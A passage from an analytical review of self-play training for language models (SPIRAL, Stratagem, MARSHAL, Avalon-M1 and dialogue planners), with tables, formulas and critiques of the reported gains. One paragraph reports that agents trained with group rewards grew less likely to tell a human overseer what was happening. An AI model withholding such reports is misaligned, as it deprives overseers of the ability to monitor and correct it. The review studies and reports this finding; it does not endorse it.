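Six of the benchmarks are mathematics tests, ranging from school problems to competition questions. The other two are GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained models to imitate 25,000 winning records from games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself. The average scores were:

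| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | +1.4 |

Self-play beat imitation on all five models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Liu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and got averages of 44.5 ± 0.5 for self-play and 39.6 ± 0.4 for imitation, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Doubling the number of games used for imitation did not help. Still, imitation alone improved this model more than half as much as self-play did.

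The large gains all came from base models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1, gained only 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had been through post-training. Its eight published scores average 74.3 before self-play and 75.3 after, though the paper gives the averages as 74.10 and 75.91, which would be a larger gain. Three of the eight scores fell. Chat models have also had post-training, so these small gains are a better guide to what SPIRAL would add to them than the base models' gains are.

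Self-play did almost as well as direct practice in mathematics. RLVR on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, only 1.5 points above self-play. Self-play followed by RLVR reached 46.5, and RLVR followed by self-play reached 48.1, so each kind of training adds something to the other. But the similar scores from such different training also suggest that both mainly bring out abilities the base model already had.

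The choice of games had a modest effect on the average score. Training on Kuhn poker alone gave an average of 43.4, compared with 41.3 for tic-tac-toe alone and 40.0 for negotiation alone. Tic-tac-toe and poker together gave 41.3, less than poker alone, and all three games gave 44.5.

#### What the model carried over

Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to reasoning habits useful in both games and mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions from different stages of training. The share containing expected-value calculations rose from 15% to 78% for games and from 12% to 28% for mathematics solutions. For example, a model holding a jack might reason that calling a bet will lose 2 chips and folding only 1. By the end of training, the model reasoned case by case in about 70% of both games and mathematics solutions.

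These counts show which habits accompanied the higher scores but not whether they caused them. A solution can also look systematic and be wrong. One of the examples that Liu and colleagues give of successful transfer is a solution to the equation

$$m^2 + 2\cdot 3^n = m\,(2^{n+1}-1)$$

The model checks $n=0$ to $n=3$, finds the solutions $m=6$ and $m=9$ at $n=3$, and then states that there are none for larger $n$. But $m=9$ and $m=54$ are both solutions at $n=5$.

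### Random and fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues tested whether the opponent had to be a copy of the model by training Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against three other opponents. One chose random legal moves, and the others were the language models Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

Training against the random player collapsed. That player never makes an invalid move, so the model can win only if it makes no invalid moves in the whole game. If 40% of its moves are valid, it makes five valid moves in a row only about 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this the "curse of turns". In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the model and makes invalid moves too, so even a weak model wins often enough to learn from its wins.

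The model trained against Gemini learned to beat it, winning none of its games after 16 updates but 62.5% after 384. Its benchmark average was 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0, and the model trained against Mistral averaged 29.6. The model trained by self-play on the same game averaged 43.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model facing a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's habits, while self-play keeps the challenge at the right level. They also report that the self-play model won 51% to 52% of games against a copy from 16 updates earlier. This fits their account, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy.

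Early trouble making legal moves complicates the comparison. The model trained against Gemini won no games at first and had less time to learn from winning. Starting every run from a model that already knew the rules would show more clearly whether training against a changing opponent leads to better reasoning.

### Would almost any reward have worked?

Some base models improve at mathematics even when the reward is meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, one of SPIRAL's benchmarks, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. They attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move the policy. Clipping can reinforce a model's existing behavior even when rewards are random. For example, this model already reasoned by writing code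 without running it in 65% of answers, and that share rose to over 90%. Llama3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from the same kind of reward.

SPIRAL's results partly fit this pattern, with large gains on Qwen base models and a small one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Octothinker, which gained 8 points, is a Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics, so its gain also fits the view that self-play draws on abilities from pretraining. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as strengthening reasoning patterns that pretrained models already possess. It is still disputed whether game results help to select the good patterns.

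Liu and colleagues reply that if any reward were enough, training against random opponents would have worked, but it failed. This reply is weak because the model almost never won in that run and so had few successes to reinforce, whereas a random reward reinforces many answers regardless of quality. The runs against Mistral and Gemini are better evidence because they used the same game and the model did win, yet its benchmark average did not rise. SPIRAL's published update formula also has no clipping term, so the mechanism that Shao and colleagues describe may not apply to it.

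Practice with the answer format may explain part of the gain. Feng and colleagues, who later built on SPIRAL's code, print the prompts they used for games and for mathematics tests. Both include instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so a base model that plays thousands of games is also practising how to answer the tests. The runs against Mistral and Gemini suggest that such practice is not enough. A more direct test would keep SPIRAL's self-play games but assign the wins and losses at random.

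### A chat model plays about as well

Self-play clearly made the base model better at games. The table shows how often it won against Gemini-2.0-Flash on the training games and on larger versions it had not seen:

| Game | Untrained base model | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, 3×3 | 17.5% | 46.9% | 54.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe, 5×5 (held-out) | 5.5% | 17.8% | 27.3% |
| Kuhn poker, 3 cards | 21.5% | 43.6% | 53.9% |
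| Kuhn poker, 5 cards (held-out) | 21.9% | 28.6% | 50.1% |
| Simple Negotiation, 5 resources | 15.6% | 26.7% | 33.2% |
| Simple Negotiation, 8 resources (held-out) | 5.5% | 8.7% | 31.0% |

The results on the larger versions of the games are the best evidence that self-play taught something more general than a list of moves. The self-play model kept most of its strength in poker and negotiation, while the model trained by imitation lost much of its strength.

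An untrained base model is a low standard, however, because it often fails to follow the rules. Liu and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned Qwen model without SPIRAL training. Across the training games and a set of held-out games, the instruction-tuned model won 57.6% of games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, and the self-play model won 59.5%. On the three training games alone, the instruction-tuned model was slightly ahead, by 49.1% to 47.1%. The self-play model's small overall lead therefore came from games that neither the SPIRAL run nor imitation training had covered.

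The largest difference was in Simple Negotiation, where the instruction-tuned model won 46.2% of games and the self-play model won 33.2%. With 512 games per test, chance is very unlikely to explain a 13-point gap, though it could explain the two-point differences in the averages. Training on negotiation alone raised the win rate only to 39.1%. In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the self-play model led by about 3.5 points on average.

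These results weaken the case for self-play as a source of strategy. Ordinary post-training, which usually includes preference training, produced a model that played about as well without practising against itself on these games, and did better in the training game most like a conversation. Self-play may still need less compute, since 25 hours on eight GPUs is far less than post-training a commercial chat model normally takes. But to show that self-play adds strategy a chat model lacks, an experiment would have to start from the instruction-tuned model and measure how much its win rates rise.

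The weak negotiation result also resembles the failure of self-play in the strictly competitive version of Deal or No Deal, where players likewise had little reason to share information.

Liu and colleagues argue that each game teaches a distinct skill that carries over to similar games. When models that had each been trained on a single game played each other, the poker model won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling and bank their points. They attribute this to better reasoning about probability. But the negotiation model won only 1.1%, which is very low for a game that depends so much on luck. It may have been making invalid moves or never banking its points. In the other held-out games, the leads were much smaller. The negotiation model won 55.8% of games of Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to mislead the other through conversation.

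### Stratagem: scoring the reasoning as well as the result

A reward based only on the result reinforces everything a winner wrote, including advice that is useless outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, give the example of "King beats Queen", which helps in poker but not in mathematics, whereas listing the cases and computing an expected value helps in both. Stratagem keeps SPIRAL's games and role-specific baselines but has GPT-4 score the players' reasoning. It then changes the advantage to

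$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

The first score, $\varphi$, measures how well the reasoning might transfer to other subjects:

$$\varphi = 0.35\,(\text{abstraction}) + 0.35\,(\text{structure}) + 0.30\,(\text{use of general principles})$$

GPT-4 rates each part 0, 0.5 or 1. The second score, $\psi$, measures how the reasoning develops during the game:

$$\psi = 0.35\,(\text{deepening}) + 0.25\,(\text{adaptation}) + 0.40\,(\text{coherence})$$

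Here each part is −1, 0 or 1. Empty reasoning scores −1, so $\psi$ also discourages thinking collapse.

In the tic-tac-toe example, the first player has an advantage of 0.6 after a win and −1.4 after a loss. Stratagem changes these as follows:

| First player's game | $\varphi$ | $\psi$ | SPIRAL's advantage | Stratagem's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win with abstract reasoning that develops | 1 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
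| Win with game-specific reasoning that does not develop | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Loss with abstract reasoning that develops | 1 | 1 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Loss with game-specific reasoning that does not develop | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |

The formula prevents game-specific tricks from earning a reward, but it also removes the penalty when they lose. Multiplying by $\varphi$ makes the results of games with abstract reasoning count for more, so training reinforces that reasoning only if it wins more often than expected. The $\psi$ term, by contrast, rewards reasoning that GPT-4 rates highly, even when the player loses.

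Stratagem therefore gives up one of self-play's main attractions, a reward that does not depend on anyone's opinion. GPT-4's scores act much like the reward model in RLHF, and a policy can learn to raise them without reasoning better. In one trace that Feng and colleagues mark as good abstract reasoning, a model holding a jack reasons that folding has no expected loss while calling risks 2 chips. This looks like an expected-value calculation, but the comparison is wrong because it counts the chip already in the pot against calling and not against folding.

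To check whether the scores were specific to GPT-4, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash rescore about 200 games, and their scores mostly agreed with GPT-4's. Five people who did not know which model had written each trace also rated Stratagem's reasoning as more abstract than SPIRAL's, by 4.06 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. But they rated the same qualities that training had rewarded, and neither check measured whether the reasoning was correct.

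#### The results, and a rerun of SPIRAL

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Stratagem and, for comparison, reran SPIRAL from its official code. Averaging their scores on the eight benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used gives:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.1 |
| SPIRAL, rerun | 37.5 |
| Stratagem without $\psi$ | 40.8 |
| Stratagem | 43.3 |

Judging by these figures, both of GPT-4's scores helped. However, some of the most striking gains rest on very few questions. Stratagem raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 20%, or from three correct answers out of 30 to six. Feng and colleagues also compared five weights for $\psi$ on these same benchmarks, so the headline result may be somewhat inflated. The chosen weight of 0.2 gave the average of 43.3, while the others gave between 38.9 and 41.7. Stratagem won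 more often than SPIRAL on three held-out games, but Feng and colleagues report only 10 matches per game.

Their rerun is also the closest thing to an independent replication of SPIRAL. Self-play raised the benchmark average by 4.4 points, less than half the 9.2 points reported in an earlier version of *SPIRAL* with the same scores for the untrained model. In the rerun, the AIME 2024 score did not change and the score on AMC-23, another competition, fell from 50% to 45%. About half of the total gain came from one benchmark, Minerva Math. The other seven improved by an average of 2.5 points.

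Feng and colleagues were presenting a competing method, Stratagem, and had less reason than SPIRAL's developers to get the best results from SPIRAL. They also trained on two A100 GPUs instead of eight H100s. If their rerun understates SPIRAL's performance, it also overstates Stratagem's lead. Stratagem improved on the untrained model by 10.3 points, almost the same as the 10.5 points in the latest version of *SPIRAL*. The developers of MARSHAL, another self-play method, have also compared it with SPIRAL.

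### From fixed games to tasks the model writes

SPIRAL's performance levels off with longer training, and its lead authors have since turned to tasks that change as the model improves. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe self-play with language models as often unstable and note that methods like SPIRAL can collapse. SPADE uses one model as both designer and agent. The designer writes a task as a computer program, along with a hint, and the agent attempts the task with and without the hint.

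The designer's reward is the agent's average score with the hint minus its average score without it, so averages of 0.8 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.5. The reward is zero for tasks that are impossible even with the hint and for tasks the agent can already solve without it. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight benchmarks than the best method that used a fixed set of tasks.

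This reward addresses part of Brown's objection to games in which one model sets problems for another. It gives the designer no reason to set impossible problems, but the designer could still set pointless ones, such as 30-digit multiplications, because a hint containing most of the answer would make them easy. SPADE also bases its tasks on documents from a large pretraining corpus, which should make such problems less common.

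## MARSHAL: adding cooperative games and credit for each turn

SPIRAL gives every turn in a game the same credit and trains only on zero-sum games. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a cooperative card game to tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and credits each turn only with what happens from that turn onward. It also starts from Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to follow instructions and reason step by step, whereas most of SPIRAL's gains came from base models. Its results therefore give a better idea of what self-play adds to a finished chat model.

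### Credit from each turn onward

A single score for a whole game is a poor guide to which turns helped. Suppose a player in a cooperative game scores a point for the team on each of the first two turns, then throws away a card the team needed on the third. If the total of 2 is above average, an update based on it reinforces all three turns, including the mistake.

MARSHAL uses the points as they arrive. If $r_j$ is the reward on turn $j$ of a game with $K$ turns, the advantage of turn $k$ is

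$$A_k = R_k - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{R}^p), \qquad R_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j$$

Here $\mathbf{R}^p$ contains these sums for every turn that role $p$ took in the current batch of games. Suppose a player's rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and the mean for that role is 1.2:

| Turn | Reward | Reward from this turn onward | MARSHAL's advantage | Advantage if every turn gets the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
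| 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

The first turn scored nothing but still gets full credit, because it may have set up the later points, for example by giving a useful hint. The third turn gets no credit for the point on turn 2, which it could not have caused. In the game with the discarded card, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and the advantages become +0.8, −0.2 and −1.2, so training now discourages the mistake.

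The third turn in the table scored a point but has a negative advantage because few points remain late in a game, while the mean covers early and late turns together. The model does not learn to avoid scoring, because a third turn that scored nothing would have an even lower advantage of −1.2, so the better move still becomes more likely over many games. But the shared mean makes the update noisier than necessary. If third turns had their own mean of 0.5, scoring would have an advantage of +0.5 and failing to score would have one of −0.5.

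A method called MT-GRPO compares rewards turn by turn. Yuan and colleagues object that because games vary in length, few remain to compare on late turns, and that a turn's immediate reward is a poor measure of its later effects. They trained a tic-tac-toe model with each method, and the one trained with MARSHAL did better on five of six games.

MARSHAL's other change is to take the mean separately for each role, much as SPIRAL does with its running baselines. Yuan and colleagues say this matters mainly when the roles have different expected results, as in tic-tac-toe, where the first player has a clear advantage. The two players in their cooperative game have similar results, so it matters less there.

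Turn-level credit also matters less in some games than in others. In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, players receive a reward only at the end, so the total reward from each turn onward is nearly the same for all of a player's turns. The method should make the most difference in the cooperative game, where players score points during play.

### Hanabi and the other games

That cooperative game is a small version of Hanabi, in which each player can see the other's cards but not their own. The two players share a score and must play the cards of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a shared information token on a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. A hint scores nothing by itself, so its value depends on what the partner does next.

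Mini Hanabi, the training version, has two colours and two ranks. Each player holds three cards, and the highest score is 4. Playing a card out of order uses up one of three lives, and losing all three reduces the score to zero.

Each training game has a harder relative for testing:

- Connect Four for tic-tac-toe.
- Leduc Hold'em for Kuhn poker. It has six cards and two rounds of betting, with a shared card revealed between them.
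- Simple Hanabi for Mini Hanabi. It has three colours and five-card hands, and the highest score is 6.

Yuan and colleagues trained a specialist on each of the three training games and a generalist on all of them, with 200 updates per model. They doubled the tic-tac-toe reward to bring it into line with the other games. Each valid reply also added 0.05 to the reward, while an invalid one subtracted 10 and ended the game. Their formula for the "length penalty" gives short replies a bonus of up to 0.5, which falls to zero at 2,048 tokens. Unlike SPIRAL, MARSHAL also includes a KL penalty.

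In the tests, the model played against search programs in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and against equilibrium players in the poker games. He and colleagues later used similar opponents for Strat-Reasoner. An equilibrium player does not adapt to exploit a weakness, so the poker tests do not measure how easily another opponent could beat the model. In Hanabi, the model's partner was a copy of itself.

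### Stronger play, mostly in Hanabi

The table shows the published results averaged over both seats. In tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Poker results are in chips per game.

| Game | Untrained Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, weaker search program | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Kuhn poker | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| Mini Hanabi, out of 4 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 2.17 |
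| Connect Four, weaker search program (held-out) | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.60 |
| Leduc Hold'em (held-out) | −0.66 | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| Simple Hanabi, out of 6 (held-out) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.21 |

Yuan and colleagues report improvements of 28.7% on Leduc and 22.9% on Simple Hanabi. Both figures are points on a scale from the worst result of any model they tested to the best possible result. The Hanabi figure is correct, since the score rose from 0.83 to 2.21 out of 6, or from about 14% to 37%. The Leduc figure appears to compare the generalist with SPIRAL. The generalist scores 54.6 on Leduc and untrained Qwen3-4B about 38, so training added about 16 points. The generalist still loses half a chip per game, while perfect play would break even.

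The Kuhn poker results are very weak evidence. A player wins or loses at least one chip in every game, so an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of at least 0.03 chips, which is more than the difference between the untrained model and the generalist.

The improvement in Hanabi is too large to be chance, but it is less clear that the model learned to cooperate. The tic-tac-toe specialist had never played with a partner, yet it scored 2.02 in Mini Hanabi, an improvement about four-fifths as large as the Hanabi specialist's. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play builds general skills such as planning over several turns. But part of the explanation is that finishing replies in time matters a lot to the score. When they trained a tic-tac-toe specialist without the length bonus, the share of its Mini Hanabi games lost to overlong replies rose from 9.6% to 20.4%, and its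 score fell to 1.53.

Results with a larger model were similar. Before training, Qwen3-8B earned less than 5% of the points in Simple Hanabi, a third of the smaller model's share. This suggests it often failed to complete its moves. After training, it earned 37%, the same as the 4-billion-parameter generalist.

The Hanabi scores also come only from games between copies of the same model, so they may depend on private conventions, such as a colour hint meaning "play your first card". Yuan and colleagues did not test their models with human partners or different language models, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain with other partners.

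### Training against a fixed opponent

To test the value of self-play, Yuan and colleagues trained two specialists against fixed opponents. The tic-tac-toe specialist trained against the weaker search program, which was also one of its test opponents. It averaged +0.30 against that program, compared with +0.07 for the self-play specialist. But in Connect Four it averaged −0.74, worse than the untrained model, and it scored only 1.40 in Mini Hanabi. The researchers call this overfitting, and the Connect Four result supports them.

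The Kuhn specialist that practised against the equilibrium player did far worse. It lost every game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and scored zero in both versions of Hanabi. A model would be unlikely to lose every game through poor strategy alone, so this one was probably making invalid moves, perhaps by answering as if it were still playing poker. Its mathematics scores were still close to the untrained model's on most tests.

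Training against a fixed opponent did not always lead to worse results outside games. Working alone on seven mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, the tic-tac-toe specialist trained against a fixed opponent averaged 65.9, the highest score of any model in the study. The specialist trained by self-play averaged 63.5. This conflicts with SPIRAL's finding that reasoning improved only with a changing opponent. A few questions account for part of the difference, since the fixed-opponent model solved 15 of 30 AIME problems and the self-play specialist solved 12. But Yuan and colleagues started from a model that could already make legal moves, so its early training avoided the long run of defeats that weakened SPIRAL's comparison.

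### Mixed evidence for turn-level credit

Yuan and colleagues also retrained the specialists with each of their changes to GRPO removed in turn, and concluded that both changes are essential. The figures for the games used in training do not support such a strong conclusion.

Removing turn-level credit raised the Kuhn specialist's score as first player from 79.0 to 92.5 on the 100-point scale. That difference is only 0.03 chips per game and could easily be chance, so it isn't strong evidence against the method. Removing the separate means for each role raised the tic-tac-toe specialist's average on its own game from 53.7 to 57.0.

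Removing turn-level credit lowered the Hanabi specialist's score only from 2.22 to 2.13 in Mini Hanabi and from 2.04 to 1.84 in Simple Hanabi, although Hanabi should be the best case for it. The effects were larger in games that a specialist had not trained on. For example, the Kuhn specialist lost an average of 0.39 chips per game at Leduc with turn-level credit and 0.73 without it.

Those larger effects may partly reflect luck, because training runs that use the same method can turn out differently. One comparison suggests that this variation is considerable. The tic-tac-toe and Kuhn specialists scored 2.02 and 1.80 in Mini Hanabi, but a model trained on both games scored only 0.98, below the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's lack of cooperative training, but the two specialists had no cooperative training either.

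The same doubt applies to MARSHAL's most striking comparison with SPIRAL. Training on all three MARSHAL games with SPIRAL's method of computing advantages gave a Mini Hanabi score of 1.00, less than half the generalist's 2.17. MARSHAL concludes that SPIRAL's method cannot assign credit well enough for cooperative games. But the Hanabi specialist trained without turn-level credit scored 2.13, even though its training also credited every turn with the whole game's result. Whole-game credit therefore cannot be the only cause of the low score. SPIRAL's running baseline may have worked badly with three games at once, or the run may have been unlucky.

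Turn-level credit is still sensible, and it should help more in longer games with frequent rewards than in games where each player takes only a few turns. MARSHAL's experiments do not measure that benefit well.

### From games to debate and teamwork

Yuan and colleagues were most interested in whether game training would help models work together on other tasks. They put their models into two existing systems. In Multi-Agent Debate (MAD), one copy argues for an answer, another argues against it and a judge decides. In AutoGen, an assistant and a second agent work through the problem together in conversation. The models had no training in either system. The averages over seven benchmarks were:

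| Model | Alone | Debate (MAD) | Cooperation (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker specialist | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi specialist | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| MARSHAL generalist | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

The generalist did best in both systems, beating the untrained model by 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in cooperation. The most prominent individual gains amount to few additional correct answers. A ten-point rise on AIME in AutoGen means 20 correct answers out of 30 instead of 17, and a 7.6-point rise on GPQA Diamond in debate means 15 more correct answers out of 198. The 8-billion-parameter generalist also improved, by 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in cooperation, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

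Working alone, the generalist averaged 62.79, below SPIRAL's 63.75 and only 2 points above the untrained model. Most of that improvement came from AQUA, a set of algebra questions, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. The untrained model scored 80.7 on AQUA in debate, so its low score when working alone may come more from unfinished or unreadable answers than from weak algebra. The generalist did slightly worse alone than the untrained model on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

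The contrast between solo and team results fits the claim that MARSHAL teaches models to work with others. Yuan and colleagues also sorted the generalist's failures in debate by cause. Problems between agents, such as ignoring another agent's argument or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors, repetition and similar problems fell by about 7%.

MARSHAL is less convincing when it argues that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games for teamwork. The Kuhn specialist, trained only to win chips from an opponent, had the same average score in AutoGen as the Hanabi specialist. A generalist trained without Hanabi averaged 80.34 in AutoGen, 1.8 points below the full generalist, and two AIME problems account for about half of that gap.

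MARSHAL also quotes reasoning that seems to carry over from games. When playing tic-tac-toe, the tic-tac-toe specialist writes that it moves second and should defend. In a debate, it writes that it is on the negative side and should look for another answer. The debate prompt assigns that role, so a model without game training might well write the same thing.

The fixed-opponent models could help settle whether self-play matters here, but the detailed scores for debate and AutoGen appear to be swapped in the published tables. If so, the tic-tac-toe specialist trained against a fixed opponent matched its self-play counterpart in debate, at 75.0, but scored lower in AutoGen, at 78.5 compared with 80.2.

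### More than two players

Each of MARSHAL's games has one other player, who is either entirely a partner or entirely a rival, so the model never has to choose an ally or decide whose advice to trust when two players disagree. Yuan and colleagues expect larger groups to be harder to train, because more players are changing at once and it is harder to tell what each one contributed.

MARSHAL also has no games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe most realistic settings as mixtures of cooperation and competition. The semi-competitive version of Deal or No Deal is a simple example of such a mixture.

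General Reasoning has since trained larger groups of model copies, though only on shared goals. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, reinforcement learning from collective rewards (RLCR). One copy of a 120-billion-parameter model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. The copies share files and write to each other on a message board. Because every teammate is a copy of the model in training, this is a cooperative form of self-play. Training covered 147 kinds of task, including software projects and financial research, and an attempt could last more than five hours.

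RLCR assigns credit in nearly the opposite way to MARSHAL. It adds up the whole group's rewards and, for most tasks, compares the total with those of other attempts at the same task. Every token from every agent then gets the same advantage, apart from small penalties for faulty tool use, so a specialist agent that did nothing useful gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that a shared reward of this kind makes updates noisier and encourages free-riding. They instead estimate how much each agent added to the result. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, avoided the problem by training only the agent in charge and freezing the others.

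RLCR still raised the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 updates. This average covers groups of different sizes and a single agent. Scale may be one reason for the improvement, since each update began with 16 attempts at each of 200 tasks, or 3,200 attempts, whereas MARSHAL's generalist learned from 384 trajectories at a time. With so many attempts, useful contributions can stand out even if the credit for any one attempt is crude. Zarov and colleagues show that shared credit can be enough, but not that it works better than estimating each agent's contribution.

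Working as a group mainly saved time. The full group of eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score over all 16 was 3.6 points higher. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but the group did worse on two of the three coding benchmarks. A single agent allowed to write as much text as the whole group recovered about four-fifths of the group's gain. Eight agents working separately, with a final step to choose the best answer, also did about as well. The researchers estimate that the group reached similar scores in about a third of the single agent's running time.

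Some of what the groups learned looks like organisation. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Training pushed the model toward teamwork by reducing its reward when it hired fewer specialists than it was allowed, but that penalty explains larger groups better than it explains reviews or lead engineers. Two other models from outside the project scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks when they worked in the same kind of group, so running several copies of a capable model is not enough by itself.

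The cooperation did not extend to every situation. *Avalon-M1* (Blanco, 2026), an article about the first release in October, reports results from a stag hunt. In this game, everyone does best if all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone loses out. Without a chief executive, the share of agents that cooperated fell from 98% to 66% during training.

Zarov and colleagues also tested how the agents treated people outside the group. The agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, at every stage of training. But in two of three scenarios they became less likely to tell a human overseer what was happening. The researchers suspect this is because no training task rewarded reporting, although they did not test that explanation.

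## Planners that advise a chat model during ordinary conversation

In most of the training described so far, a program could score the result. But a program can't determine whether a worried person feels better after a talk, and even haggling over a used mattress has no set rules for deciding who won. To train a model for such conversations, researchers usually use other language models as its practice partner and as the judge of how the conversation went.

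PPDPP and EPO each train a planner that suggests a goal for the next turn to an ordinary chat model, which then writes the reply. Cicero's planner directed its language model in much the same way. The chat model's weights stay frozen, so its English cannot drift during training. The same planner can also advise different chat models, including commercial ones that outsiders cannot retrain.

### PPDPP: a menu of strategies

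Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, trained planners to advise ChatGPT as it played a buyer, a therapist and a language teacher. Each planner is RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. It reads the conversation so far and picks one strategy from a fixed list of 11 for the buyer, 8 for the therapist or 5 for the teacher. Each strategy corresponds to a ready-made instruction, such as "Please propose a new price or a new price range." ChatGPT receives the instruction and writes the reply.

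The planner first learns by supervised fine-tuning to predict the strategies people used in labelled dialogues. Reinforcement learning then runs for 1,000 simulated conversations of up to eight turns. In each conversation, one copy of ChatGPT follows the planner's instructions, and another plays the seller, patient or student without a planner.

After each turn, a third copy acts as judge. For emotional support, it chooses between four answers: the patient feels worse (−1), the same (−0.5) or better (0.5), or the problem is solved (1). Deng and colleagues sample this answer ten times and take the average, so six answers of "better" and four of "solved" give 0.7. The conversation counts as a success once the average reaches 0.5. Until then, the planner receives a reward of −0.1 for each turn. Tutoring counts as a success only when all ten samples agree that the student translated the whole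 sentence correctly from English into Italian.

For bargaining, the judge only decides whether there is a deal and at what price. A formula does the rest:

$$\text{price score} = \frac{\text{listed price} - \text{deal price}}{\text{listed price} - \text{buyer's target}}$$

The policy update is REINFORCE without a baseline, applied to the choice of strategy. Each choice gets credit for the rewards from that turn on, with a negligible discount. (The published formula has a minus sign, which would make rewarded strategies less likely and is presumably a slip.)

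### A mattress for $137.50

One of the published dialogues shows where each judgement comes from:

| Step | What happens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The planner learns the menu and imitates labelled dialogues | Human judgement |
| Set-up | The mattress is listed at $150 and the buyer's target is $135 | Fact of the task |
| First turn | The planner picks a vague request for a lower price, and the seller offers $145 | Planner's choice, then LLM judgement by the seller |
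| Next three turns | The planner picks "disagree" each time, and the seller drops to $140, holds, then offers $137.50 | Planner's choice, then LLM judgement by the seller |
| Last turn | The planner picks "agree", and the judge reports a deal at $137.50 | Planner's choice, then LLM judgement by the judge |
| Reward | 12.5 / 15 = 0.83 | Arithmetic on the facts of the task |

Without a planner, ChatGPT revealed its $135 budget in its first reply to the seller's price and kept repeating it. The seller never lowered the $150 price, and they reached no deal.

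The three refusals worked because the seller lowered its price. But the seller's prompt contains only the listed price, with no minimum, and the seller gains nothing by refusing to go lower. In Deal or No Deal, the rules fix what each object is worth to each player, whereas here the seller's lowest price depends on how ChatGPT tends to respond. The planner may therefore be learning how many refusals it takes to get ChatGPT to lower the price.

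The size of the turn penalty also matters. With four turns at −0.1, the whole conversation scored 0.43. If the buyer had accepted $140 on the third turn, it would have scored 0.67 − 0.2, or 0.47, so with this penalty a worse price gives a higher score.

### What PPDPP gained

The table shows how often each version succeeded and the average number of turns it needed. In bargaining, any deal counts as a success. The prompting methods involve no training, only instructions for ChatGPT or a second model to think about strategy.

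| Version | Bargaining | Emotional support | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 38.3%, 6.5 turns | 76.9%, 5.1 turns | 69.0%, 3.9 turns |
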